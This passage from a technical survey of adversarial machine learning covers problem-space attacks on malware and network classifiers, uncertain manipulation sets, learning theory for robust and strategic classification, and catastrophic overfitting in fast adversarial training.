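Pierazzi and colleagues divide the conditions on $o'$ into four groups:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker may be able to add code automatically, for example, but not remove it.
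- **Preserved semantics.** The new program has to do what the old one did.
- **Plausibility.** It has to look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change has to survive whatever happens before classification, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count two programs as equivalent if they pass the same finite suite of tests, though the tests can miss differences. People often have to judge whether an example is plausible. With text, both meaning and plausibility are hard to check. If an attacker rewords a favourable product review so that a classifier rates it as unfavourable, only readers can confirm that the review still sounds favourable.

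A defender can't avoid these conditions by searching the feature space and translating the worst vector back into a program. Many programs can share the same feature vector, and some vectors match no program. Changing one feature also tends to change others. For example, a new call to a system function needs valid parameters and imported code, which have features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes "side-effect features". If the search selects a change $\delta$, the finished program has the features $\varphi(o)+\delta+\eta$, where the side effects $\eta$ vary between programs and generally can't be computed in advance. The projection step in PGD, which for an $\ell_\infty$ ball only limits each pixel's change, has no simple counterpart here.

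Searching the feature space is still somewhat useful. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a successful feature vector exists within the limits that real programs impose on features. A defender who rules out every successful vector in a large enough set has therefore ruled out the real attacks too, though an oversized set has the drawbacks described earlier. A successful vector also guarantees a real attack if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of feature values. Attackers can do this with the pixels in an image file but rarely with the features of a program, so attacks on image classifiers are a poor guide to what is possible elsewhere.

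In an experiment with about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically altered malicious apps to evade two malware detectors, usually within minutes per app. The first detector, DREBIN, adds up weighted features. The second, Sec-SVM, is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Measuring attacks in feature space can mislead a defender, because the size of the change there mattered little to an attacker who altered the apps themselves.

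*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that defences against malware should rely on attacks carried out on real programs. Adversarial training can use such attacks because it needs only a procedure that returns altered inputs, not a formula for the manipulation set. But the procedure can produce only the kinds of change its designers built in.

### Rules that link features

In many kinds of data, one entry restricts another. For example, if an application is for an interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months, the monthly payment has to be 500, and a record that lists 450 is inconsistent. A norm ball contains many such records because every number in it can vary independently.

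In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in two security datasets. One, NSL-KDD, describes network connections, and the other describes 10,000 websites, half of them phishing sites. Network data must satisfy strict rules. For example, only TCP connections can have TCP flags, so a UDP connection with a TCP flag cannot occur on a network.

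1. They learned the rules of each domain from the data.
2. They attacked ordinary, undefended neural networks with PGD, for up to 35 steps.
3. They checked the attacked records against the rules.
4. They used a solver to repair records that broke the rules, allowing it to change up to a fifth of the features.

After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the attacked records broke the rules in both collections, with a high of 82%. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data.

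That gain depends partly on how Sheatsley and colleagues counted. They scored a record as correctly classified if the solver could not repair it, assuming that a vigilant system would discard it. About 40% of PGD's records on the phishing data were in this group. They also designed an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke the rules, and the solver could repair nearly all of them. The 82% figure therefore applies to a search that ignores the rules, and an attacker who plans for them loses far less.

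Impossible records can also harm training. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, studied classifiers trained against a simulated adversary, as in spam filtering. An unrestricted adversary may defeat the classifier with nonsensical data, so the classifier is trained against attacks that never occur. When they restricted the adversary's changes, the classifier performed better on average.

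The same rules make an attacker's work harder. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that an attacker must know which features a detector extracts and then find real packets that produce the desired values. It adds that studies of packet-level attacks have not tested whether the altered traffic can still do harm. This is a good reason to doubt some reported attacks on network detectors, but in the Android results, similar obstacles did not protect malware detectors.

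### Attackers with different costs

Even a complete list of valid changes would not settle which of them an attacker can afford. Let $c(x,z)$ be the cost of turning $x$ into $z$, and $b$ the attacker's budget. The manipulation set is then

$$U(x)=\{z : c(x,z)\le b\}$$

and a norm ball is the special case in which cost equals distance. Both $c$ and $b$ vary from one attacker to another. A criminal group with its own programmers can make changes that an amateur cannot. If the defender includes everything that the most capable attacker could do, the set may be far too large for the attackers who usually turn up.

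Attackers also compare manipulating the model with other ways to reach the same goal. Researchers have often used the example of a stop sign subtly marked so that a self-driving car misreads it. As Gilmer and colleagues remark, knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) makes the same point about medical scans. Someone with enough access to alter a scan undetected and change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record.

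These comparisons change when the defence changes. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company strengthens only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. A manipulation set based on last year's attacks may therefore omit the changes attackers make once the old ones stop working.

Defenders can also make attacks harder. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an imperfect malware classifier may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter. A social media site can ban a user at the first prohibited upload, which limits how many variations an attacker can try. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining regularly, for example every quarter, so that an attack developed against one version may fail against the next. They cite an experiment in which attackers with realistic, imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with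 100% for attackers who knew everything about the model.

### What an observed attack reveals

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) proved in *SHERLOC* that, for linear models, an observed attack does not identify the attacker, so a defender cannot infer the attacker's abilities from it alone. They describe an attacker by the three parts of a threat model: knowledge (what the attacker believes the model to be), capability and objective. For any attack and any choice of two components, some version of the third makes the attack optimal.

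A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two outputs, each of which depends on one feature. The attacker changes the features by $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to maximise

$$w_1(m_1\alpha_1)^2+w_2(m_2\alpha_2)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad k_1\alpha_1^2+k_2\alpha_2^2\le 4$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the attacker believes each output responds to its feature, $w$ is how much the attacker cares about moving each output, and $k$ is how costly each feature is to change. The defender sees that the attacker has raised feature 1 by 2 and left feature 2 alone. At least three attackers would have done this:

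| Attacker | $m$ | $w$ | $k$ | Largest possible change to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes output 1 responds more strongly | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Cares more about output 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Finds feature 2 costly to change | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | 1 |

For each of them, spending the whole budget on feature 1 is best. Lowering feature 1 by 2 would work equally well. But the third attacker has a smaller manipulation set than the other two. A defender who assumes that feature 2 is hard to change will prepare for it to change by at most 1. If the attacker left feature 2 alone only because of a mistaken belief about the model, the attacker may change it by 2 after learning more.

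The general proof constructs the missing component with matrix algebra. When that component is the attacker's capability, the proof uses a limit of the same form as the attacker's gain. All attacks that reach this limit, including the observed one, are then equally good for the attacker. So this part of the theorem shows that the observed attack is one of the attacker's best options, but not that the attacker would prefer it to the others.

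Choi and colleagues choose among the candidates by searching for an attacker whose best attacks come closest to the observed ones, and they add outside knowledge. They assume that the attacker trained a substitute model on data from the same source as the defender's, so the attacker's beliefs are more likely to be close to the defender's own model. They represent the attacker's capability as an ellipsoid of possible changes and assume that the defender knows its shape and size but not its orientation. They treat the attacker's objective similarly.

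They scored the estimates so that 1 means as good as knowing the truth and 0 means no better than the initial guess. With linear models, the inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly, but the capability score fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.17 with eight and 0.07 with sixteen. Attacks on polynomial models reveal more about the attacker, because the best attack differs from input to input. On artificial data, the capability score stayed near 1 with up to sixteen features. On real data, it was between 0.19 and 0.49 for handwritten digits. For breast cancer records it was −4.4, much worse than the initial guess. Estimates of the attacker's beliefs hardly improved when the number of observed attacks rose from 100 to 5,000.

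A wrong guess about the attacker can still help the defence. Choi and colleagues trained models against attackers with inferred beliefs and obtained 89–100% of the improvement that the true beliefs would have given. The range for inferred objectives was 72–105%. They could not measure the benefit of inferring capability, the component that corresponds to the manipulation set, because even knowing the true capability barely improved the defence in their tests. Their method also assumes that the defender knows the mathematical form of the attacker's problem and lacks only the numbers in it.

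Some features of an attacker are easier to recover than the manipulation set. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues found in *Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* that image-attack algorithms leave distinctive patterns, which a classifier can use to tell which algorithm produced an image. This does not reveal which other methods the attacker could have used.

### Learning the set from data

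If a defender has pairs of original and altered inputs, a model can learn the set from them. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, trained a generator on such pairs, including photographs of the same scene under different lighting. The generator $g$ takes an original $x$ and a list of numbers $v$, called a code, and returns an altered version of $x$. The learned set is

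$$S(x)=\{g(x,v) : \lVert v\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

This is still a norm ball, but of codes instead of pixels. A small change to the code can produce a large, realistic change in lighting, and PGD can search the codes much as it searches pixels. But the generator learns only the kinds of change that appear in the pairs, so the set may not include anything a real attacker would invent.

Sheatsley and colleagues' method needs no altered examples. It starts with a list of all possible rules of a certain form and deletes each rule that any real record breaks. Suppose the data contain TCP connections for the services SSH and DNS, and UDP connections for DNS and NTP. Under the surviving rules, a TCP connection must be for SSH or DNS, and a UDP connection for DNS or NTP, so an attacked record that combines UDP with SSH is invalid.

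If the initial list contains every possible rule, the method accepts only records it has already seen, which would exclude nearly every attack, including ones that real attackers could carry out. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore used the rules that restrict the attacker least. Rules learned from the training data still rejected 1.7% of unaltered test records in the network collection and 0.45% in the phishing collection. A rejected record may be a legitimate combination that the training data did not include, and an attacker could use such a combination too.

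Computing time for the rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Reducing the network data from 41 features to 11 kept it manageable but lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The rules also go out of date as a network changes. Obsolete rules can be deleted using new records, but it is harder to restore a rule that has become valid again.

### Systems that may not need a robust model

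Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not currently need robust models, because attacks are rare and cheaper protections exist. They support this with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

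$$z<pA$$

With $A=95\%$ and $p=1\%$, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. This leaves out the cost of training it.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 percentage points and raised it under attack by 42.3, though the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. If all errors are equally harmful, the gain outweighs the loss only if at least 15.7% of inputs are attacks. But successful attacks may be much more harmful than ordinary errors. If each does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1.8%, and if each does a hundred times as much, it falls to about 0.2%. The case for a robust model therefore depends heavily on how common attacks are and how much harm they do, and few defenders know either number. Raff and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample of predictions to estimate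 how common attacks are.

Raff and colleagues also examined eight published cases. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key, a protection that doesn't depend on listing the ways to fake a face. In another case, attackers could make malicious files look harmless to Cylance's antivirus software. A robust model was one of the few workable remedies, because the company sold the software to home users and anyone could study it.

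Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. These organisations face capable attackers or are lucrative targets, so they should find their most exposed models and make them robust. Other companies should include robustness in their long-term plans.

They estimated how likely each kind of attack is using their own judgement and publicly known cases, which can't include attacks that nobody noticed. None of the eight cases involves an AI agent that reads web pages and messages. An attacker may need only to publish some text to reach the model in such an agent.

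## What can be learned when the set is unknown

A defender who cannot specify the manipulation set may still learn about it by running attacks or watching real ones. Learning theorists have worked out when this is enough to produce a robust classifier and how many attacks it takes. Both depend on the family of classifiers, what the learner can observe, and whether the classifier may decline to answer.

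### Two measures of complexity

The standard example is the family of threshold classifiers on a line. Each has a cut-off $t$ and labels every $x\le t$ as + and every larger $x$ as −.

The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label two points − on the left and + on the right, so their VC dimension is 1. When examples come from a fixed distribution and nobody alters them, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

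The Littlestone dimension of a family of classifiers is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner. In each round of learning, the opponent presents a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent announces the correct one. The opponent may choose any labels, as long as at least one classifier in the family agrees with all of them. Theorists call a family "online learnable" if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

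With eight thresholds, the opponent can force three mistakes. It first picks a point in the middle, so four thresholds remain whichever label it announces. Repeating this leaves two, then one. The learner can avoid a fourth mistake by using the Halving algorithm, which always predicts the label that most of the remaining thresholds give, so each mistake rules out at least half of them. In general, $n$ thresholds have a Littlestone dimension of $\log_2 n$, rounded down. On the full real line, there is always another threshold between any two, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

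### Learning from a perfect attack oracle

Montasser and colleagues asked what a learner can achieve without any description of $U$. They first gave the learner a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example $(x,y)$. The oracle either certifies that the classifier predicts $y$ on all of $U(x)$ or returns an input in $U(x)$ that the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose the family contains a classifier $h^*$ with a robust risk of zero. Their simplest method, CycleRobust, turns any good online learner into a robust one:

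1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Go through the $m$ training examples, submitting the current classifier and each example to the oracle.
3. If the oracle returns an altered input $z$ for the example $(x,y)$, give the online learner $z$ with the label $y$ and continue with its updated classifier.
4. Repeat the pass until a classifier gets through all $m$ examples without an error.

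The Littlestone dimension $d_L$ limits how long this can take. Because $h^*$ is correct on all of $U(x)$, it gives $z$ the label $y$. Every label the online learner receives is therefore consistent with $h^*$, and each one corrects a mistake. The best online learners make at most $d_L$ mistakes on such a sequence, so the oracle can succeed at most $d_L$ times. Every pass except the last contains a success, so there are at most $d_L+1$ passes and $m(d_L+1)$ calls. This bound does not depend on the size of $U(x)$, which can be infinite.

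For example, suppose there are eight thresholds, 1 to 8, and inputs are whole numbers. The two training examples are the input 1, labelled +, and the input 9, labelled −. An attacker can raise the 1 as far as 5 and lower the 9 as far as 6, but the learner does not know this. The learner starts with threshold 4, and the oracle returns 5, an altered version of the first input that threshold 4 labels −. The threshold must therefore be at least 5, and the learner tries 6. On the second example the oracle returns 6, which threshold 6 labels +, so the threshold must be below 6. Only threshold 5 is left, and the oracle finds no altered version of either input that it mislabels. The learner has therefore found the only robust threshold in four oracle calls.

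The final classifier also does well on new data. It depends on at most $d_L$ training examples, those on which the oracle succeeded, because running the procedure on them alone would give the same classifier. The other examples serve almost as a fresh test, which the classifier has passed against the worst attack in $U$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its robust risk is at most

$$\frac{2}{m-2d_L}\Big(d_L\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

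For eight thresholds, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 1.4%, after at most 4,000 calls.

### When the oracle is not enough

If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no finite number of calls is enough in general. Montasser and colleagues proved this with an example much like the one above. The data are two inputs at opposite ends of a line, and the attacker can move the left one anywhere up to a hidden point and the right one anywhere beyond it. Only the threshold at the hidden point is robust, and on average each answer from the oracle leaves at least a quarter of the remaining candidates possible. With $n$ thresholds, the learner needs at least $\tfrac12\log_2(n-1)$ calls, or about 10 for a million thresholds. More data would not help, since the learner already knows both inputs and their labels.

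For other families, the proven minimum is lower, about $\log\log d_L$, but it still grows without limit. A family is therefore robustly learnable from a perfect oracle if and only if it is online learnable. If the learner knows the manipulation set, a finite VC dimension is enough. Thresholds on the real line are therefore learnable only when the set is known.

The infinite case is an idealisation, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Thresholds stored as 32-bit numbers have a Littlestone dimension of at most 32. Montasser and colleagues also cite an algorithm for linear classifiers whose number of oracle calls depends on the number of bits.

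CycleRobust may need more examples than necessary, since the number it needs grows with $d_L$. A second algorithm needs a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension and a related measure, but its number of oracle calls grows exponentially in both. The guarantees are also weaker if no classifier in the family is perfectly robust. A simple voting method then gets within a factor of two of the lowest possible robust risk, so if the best classifier has a risk of 30%, the method guarantees only that the risk is at most about 60%. Another method matches the best classifier, but its number of oracle calls is exponential in the number of examples.

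A perfect oracle is hard to obtain because someone has to program the set into it, and the search is usually intractable even for a simple set. But oracles are easy to combine. A defender with one oracle for rotations and another for $\ell_\infty$ changes can cover the union of the two sets by calling both.

### Imperfect oracles and live attackers

Practical attacks such as PGD are imperfect oracles because they can miss errors. Montasser and colleagues fix one such attack $A$ and run the online learner on its successes until some classifier withstands $\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{d_L}{\delta}$ attacks in a row, each on a fresh example. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $A$ then succeeds against that classifier on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples. For $d_L=3$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, the classifier must withstand about 410 attacks in a row.

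This guarantee covers only the attacker $A$. A better search of the same set might still fool the classifier on most inputs, and so might an attacker with a different set. The method controls sampling error but not optimisation error or specification error, and it assumes that $A$ does not change over time. Even so, in 2021 it went further than the theory of ordinary adversarial training. Nobody had proved that the robustness to PGD that ordinary adversarial training achieves on the training examples carries over to new ones, and in experiments with deep networks it often did not.

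A learner can also face a live attacker who knows the current classifier and may use any method, even one that changes over time. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label, then updates. If some classifier in the family is robust to everything the attacker can do, the attacker can succeed at most $d_L$ times, by the same argument as for CycleRobust. For $n$ thresholds, some attacker can succeed a number of times proportional to $\log_2 n$ against any learner. For other families, the best upper and lower bounds may be exponentially far apart.

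This is the only one of the three guarantees that holds for a changing attacker and an unspecified set, but it relies on the defender learning from real attacks that succeed. The bound limits how many attacks succeed, but not when they succeed or how much harm each one does. The defender also has to detect every success, since an undetected fraud can't be used to correct the model, and has to be able to update the model in use.

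### A list of possible sets

Defenders usually know something about the set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the learner has a class of candidate sets that includes the true one. For instance, the learner might know that the attacker is limited to an $\ell_2$ ball but not know its radius.

Candidates of this kind are nested, each containing all the smaller ones. Because of this, if some classifier in the family is robust to the true set, ordinary examples and a finite VC dimension are enough, and the learner needs neither an oracle nor a finite Littlestone dimension. The learner prepares for the largest candidate against which some classifier still makes no errors on the training examples. The true set cannot be larger than this candidate, so preparing for the candidate also covers the true set. If the examples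 are a + at −3 and a − at 3, the threshold at 0 withstands any shift of less than 3 and no threshold withstands more, so 0 is a safe choice whatever the true radius is.

This reasoning fails if no classifier is perfectly robust, as a small example from Lechner and colleagues shows. A quarter of the data is the input $x_1$, labelled 1, and three quarters is $x_3$, labelled 0. A third input, $x_2$, occurs only through an attack. The attacker can turn only $x_1$ into $x_2$ under the smaller candidate set, but can turn either $x_1$ or $x_3$ into $x_2$ under the larger one.

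| Answer on $x_2$ | Robust risk, smaller set | Robust risk, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The best classifier depends on the attacker's true manipulation set, which cannot be identified from any amount of unaltered data. Lechner and colleagues proved that, with a perfect attack oracle, any family of classifiers with finite VC dimension is learnable when the candidate manipulation sets are nested, even if no classifier is perfectly robust.

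Uncertainty about the shape of the set is harder to handle than uncertainty about its size. Suppose the attacker can move one of the earlier examples at −3 and 3 by up to 3.9 and the other by up to 1.9, but the learner does not know which is which. If the left example can move farther, it can reach 0 and the right one cannot, so the correct answer at 0 is +. In the opposite case, the correct answer is −. A learner without an oracle will be wrong in one of the two cases. With an oracle, the learner can train one classifier for each shape, such as one for each norm, and use the oracle to choose among them. If each side has its own radius and the learner knows nothing about either radius, even a perfect oracle is not enough.

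### Permission to abstain

Lechner and colleagues then let the classifier decline altered inputs without penalty, but still counted declining an unaltered one as an error. This makes the last problem solvable without an oracle. The learner trains one classifier assuming that only the left example moves, which puts the threshold near 3, and another assuming that only the right one moves, which puts it near −3. It answers where the two classifiers agree and declines inputs between the two thresholds.

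A more general version works for every possible manipulation set $U$, without any information about it. The learner keeps all the classifiers in the family that fit the training data and answers only when they all agree. If the family contains a classifier $h^*$ that is robust to $U$, the learner keeps $h^*$. Any answer it gives is then also $h^*$'s answer, which is correct on all of $U(x)$, so the learner never answers an altered input wrongly.

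The remaining risk is that the learner declines too many ordinary inputs. To limit this, Lechner and colleagues require a finite "disagreement coefficient", which roughly means that nearly identical classifiers disagree only on a small region. Thresholds meet this condition. The learner declines only inputs between the rightmost + and the leftmost − in the training data, and after 1,000 examples a new ordinary input falls into this gap with a probability of at most about 0.2%. Thresholds on the real line are therefore easy to learn if the learner may abstain, although no learner that always has to answer can learn them with a perfect oracle.

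An attacker may be able to make the classifier decline nearly every altered input, as with the method of Goldwasser and colleagues. Lechner and colleagues count declining an altered input as success.

### People who change their own features

In strategic classification, the people being classified do the manipulating, and they only want to be accepted. A loan applicant may open or close credit cards to raise a credit score, and a student may take easier courses to raise a grade average. These changes do not affect whether they are truly qualified. The classifier makes a mistake if, after these changes, it accepts an unqualified person or rejects a qualified one.

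Most earlier work assumed that the learner knows what people can change. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) dropped this assumption and gave each person a different, hidden manipulation set. For example, a wealthy student can retake an admission test more often than a poor one, and the college cannot tell how often. In the paper's main case, each set is a ball around the person's original features, with a known measure of distance but an unknown radius. One of $n$ candidate rules makes no mistakes, and the learner has to find it.

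If the learner sees a person's original features before choosing a rule, it can use Strategic Halving. The learner calculates how far the person would have to move to satisfy each remaining rule, then applies the rule with the median distance. If that rule wrongly accepts the person, every rule that was as close or closer would have accepted them too, so the learner discards all of those. If it wrongly rejects the person, the learner discards every rule that was as far away or farther. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner that starts with $n$ rules makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, or nine with 1,000 rules.

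With less information, the learner's mistakes can rise from about $\log_2 n$ to about $n$, which is no better than trying the rules one by one. The table shows the worst cases that Shao and colleagues found, ignoring constant and smaller factors. The last column applies when people arrive at random from a fixed population and the learner must reach an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$.

| What the learner sees | Mistakes if an opponent picks the people | People needed if they arrive at random |
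|---|---|---|
| Original features before choosing a rule, altered ones after | $\log n$ | $\log n/\varepsilon$ |
| Both, but only after choosing | $n$ | at most $\log^2 n/\varepsilon$ |
| Only the altered features | $n$ | unknown |
| Neither | $n$ | $n/\varepsilon$ |
| Any of these, if the sets are not balls | $n$ | $n/\varepsilon$ |

An example with a star-shaped set of features explains the jump in the second row. The star has a centre and $n$ points, each one step from the centre, and each of the $n$ rules accepts exactly one point. The learner has to commit to a rule before it sees the person:

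- If it accepts nobody, the opponent sends a qualified person from the centre who can move one step. Rejecting this person is a mistake, but every candidate rule would have accepted them, so the learner can't discard any.
- If it accepts the centre, the opponent sends an unqualified person from there who cannot move. Again the learner can't discard any rule.
- If it accepts one of the points, the opponent sends an unqualified person who is already there. The learner can discard only the rule for that point.

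A learner that does not randomise therefore makes $n-1$ mistakes, one per person. If the learner randomises, the opponent needs roughly $n^2$ people to force that many mistakes.

With the live attacker that Montasser and colleagues studied, every successful attack gives the learner an input and its correct label. When a strategic classifier rejects a qualified person, however, the learner finds out only that the right rule accepts something within that person's reach, and it does not know how far the person can reach.

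The last row of the table resembles the result on nested sets. When manipulation sets are balls, the rules can be ordered from easiest to hardest for a given person to satisfy, and Strategic Halving relies on that order. Without it, even the most informative kind of observation helps little.

### Unknown manipulation graphs

Later work describes the possible changes as a graph, with an arrow from one set of features to another if a person can move from the first to the second. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a learner that knows the graph can keep its mistakes to the order of $k\ln n$ if each person has at most $k$ options. The ordinary Halving algorithm may make infinitely many mistakes. In the star graph, for example, most of the rules reject any given point, so Halving accepts nobody and learns nothing from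 its mistakes.

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, studied a learner that has only a finite list of graphs, one of which is the true one. For people who arrive at random, their method is as follows:

1. The learner looks at a person's original features and applies a rule that rejects exactly those features and accepts everything else.
2. The person makes one of the possible changes, chosen at random, which reveals one arrow of the graph.
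3. After enough people, the learner looks for a graph and a rule that together account for every change it has seen and every person's true label. Among these pairs, it picks the one whose graph gives the people it has seen the fewest options.

The last condition prevents the learner from choosing a graph with far too many arrows, which would fit the observations equally well but make the manipulation set too large. The method needs about $k\log G/\varepsilon$ more people than it would if the graph were known, where $G$ is the number of graphs on the list. Cohen and colleagues proved that some dependence on $\log G$ is unavoidable. But a bank could hardly train this way, because it would have to approve every applicant who changed anything.

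If an opponent picks the people, the learner can keep its number of mistakes to at most the order of $d_Lk\log k+\log G$, again provided that it sees the original features before choosing a rule. If it sees them only afterward, there are cases with $n$ graphs and $n$ rules in which every deterministic learner makes at least $n-1$ mistakes.

*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gave the first positive result for a learner that never sees the original features. It adapted the Littlestone dimension to strategic behaviour. For a known graph, the adapted dimension equals the fewest mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee, which can be far smaller than a bound based on $k$ suggests. For example, if people can move freely among a million sets of features, any rule in effect accepts everyone or no one, and the learner needs only one mistake to find out which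 is right. For an unknown graph, the paper's learner merges all the graphs on the list into one. Its mistakes grow with the largest number of options that anyone has in the merged graph, so a long and varied list can lead to many mistakes.

Ahmadi and colleagues left open how much randomisation can help. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for randomised learners, but only for those given the graph from the start. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) describes a case with three sets of features and two candidate rules in which some standard learning methods make infinitely many mistakes, even though one of the rules is perfect.

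### Substitutes for knowing the set

These theorems show that a learner doesn't need an explicit description of the manipulation set, but if it can't abstain, it needs some other access that covers the true set. That access can be a perfect oracle that searches the set, a live attacker who acts within it, or a list of candidate sets or graphs that includes it. If the oracle searches only small pixel changes, CycleRobust's classifier is guaranteed to withstand only those changes. Montasser and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat information about the set as a resource, like training data, and state how much of it a method uses.

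Abstention is the exception, because the unanimous vote uses no information about the manipulation set. Its guarantee still requires the family of classifiers to include one that is robust to the true set, as do most of the stronger guarantees for learners that always answer. This requirement is an indirect assumption about the attacker, and it becomes less plausible as the set grows.

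## Finding the worst case during training

CycleRobust needs a perfect attack oracle, but someone training a deep network has only an approximate search such as FGSM or PGD. Each update can correct only the errors this search finds, and training can make the search worse.

### The loss under attack as a lower bound

The loss that an attack $A$ finds is only a lower bound on the highest loss in the assumed set $S(x)$:

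$$L(\theta,A(x),y)\;\le\;\max_{z\in S(x)}L(\theta,z,y)$$

The defender wants to lower the maximum loss over $S(x)$, but training lowers the loss at $A(x)$. That loss may fall because the model has become more robust throughout $S(x)$, or because the weights have changed so that $A$ misses the worst inputs. FGSM and PGD both follow the model's gradients, so the weights determine where these attacks search as well as what the model predicts.

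Suppose that an attacker can change an image in one direction only, and let $t$, between −1 and 1, be the change as a fraction of the budget. The model's margin, which is positive when its answer is correct, is

$$m(t)=1-0.1t-8t^2(1-t^2)$$

At $t=0$ the slope is −0.1, so FGSM moves in the positive direction and takes one full-size step to $t=1$. The margin there is 0.9, and the model appears safe. In fact it errs on more than half of the values of $t$, and the margin is lowest, at about −1.07, near $t=0.71$. PGD with steps of 0.25 exposes the error on its second step:

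| Steps taken | $t$ | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.55 | −4.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.04 | 1.4 |

After the third step the slope is positive, so PGD turns back to 0.5. The size of the steps matters as well as their number. Two steps of 0.5 pass through the error and end at $t=1$, so an attack that returns only its last point misses the error.

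With the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, FGSM finds a loss of 0.34, but the maximum is 1.37. An update based on $t=1$ raises a margin that is already positive and may not correct the errors in between.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The same failure occurs in practice. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, and it withstood FGSM but not PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this failure can happen suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with a single-step attack gains some real robustness, then loses it within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while still withstanding that attack.

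"Fast Is Better Than Free" aimed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. When each pixel value could change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, a CIFAR-10 model trained with FGSM had 0% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Starting FGSM from a random point within that range raised accuracy to 44.0%, and also increasing the step size from 8 to 10 raised it to 46.1%. With a step size of 16, accuracy fell to 0%. The best of these runs took 12 minutes. Training with seven-step PGD and the same time-saving techniques reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes.

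In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded the collapse around epoch 23, when accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times that under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been finding attacks nearly as strong as PGD's.

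They explain this by the shape of the loss. FGSM finds the exact worst point of an $\ell_\infty$ ball if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. To measure how close this is to true, they computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. This "gradient alignment" dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, after which the gradient at the image was almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

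The collapse does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced it in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

A random start only postpones the problem. With it, FGSM training worked up to a radius of 9 instead of 6, but at 10 the accuracy was again 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

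Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making attacks more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every PGD perturbation to end at a corner of the ball, which removed most of the variety, and training worked just as well (50.6% against 50.5%). They concluded that random starts help because they shorten the average perturbation, and gradients are more reliable over short distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8 to 7 reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

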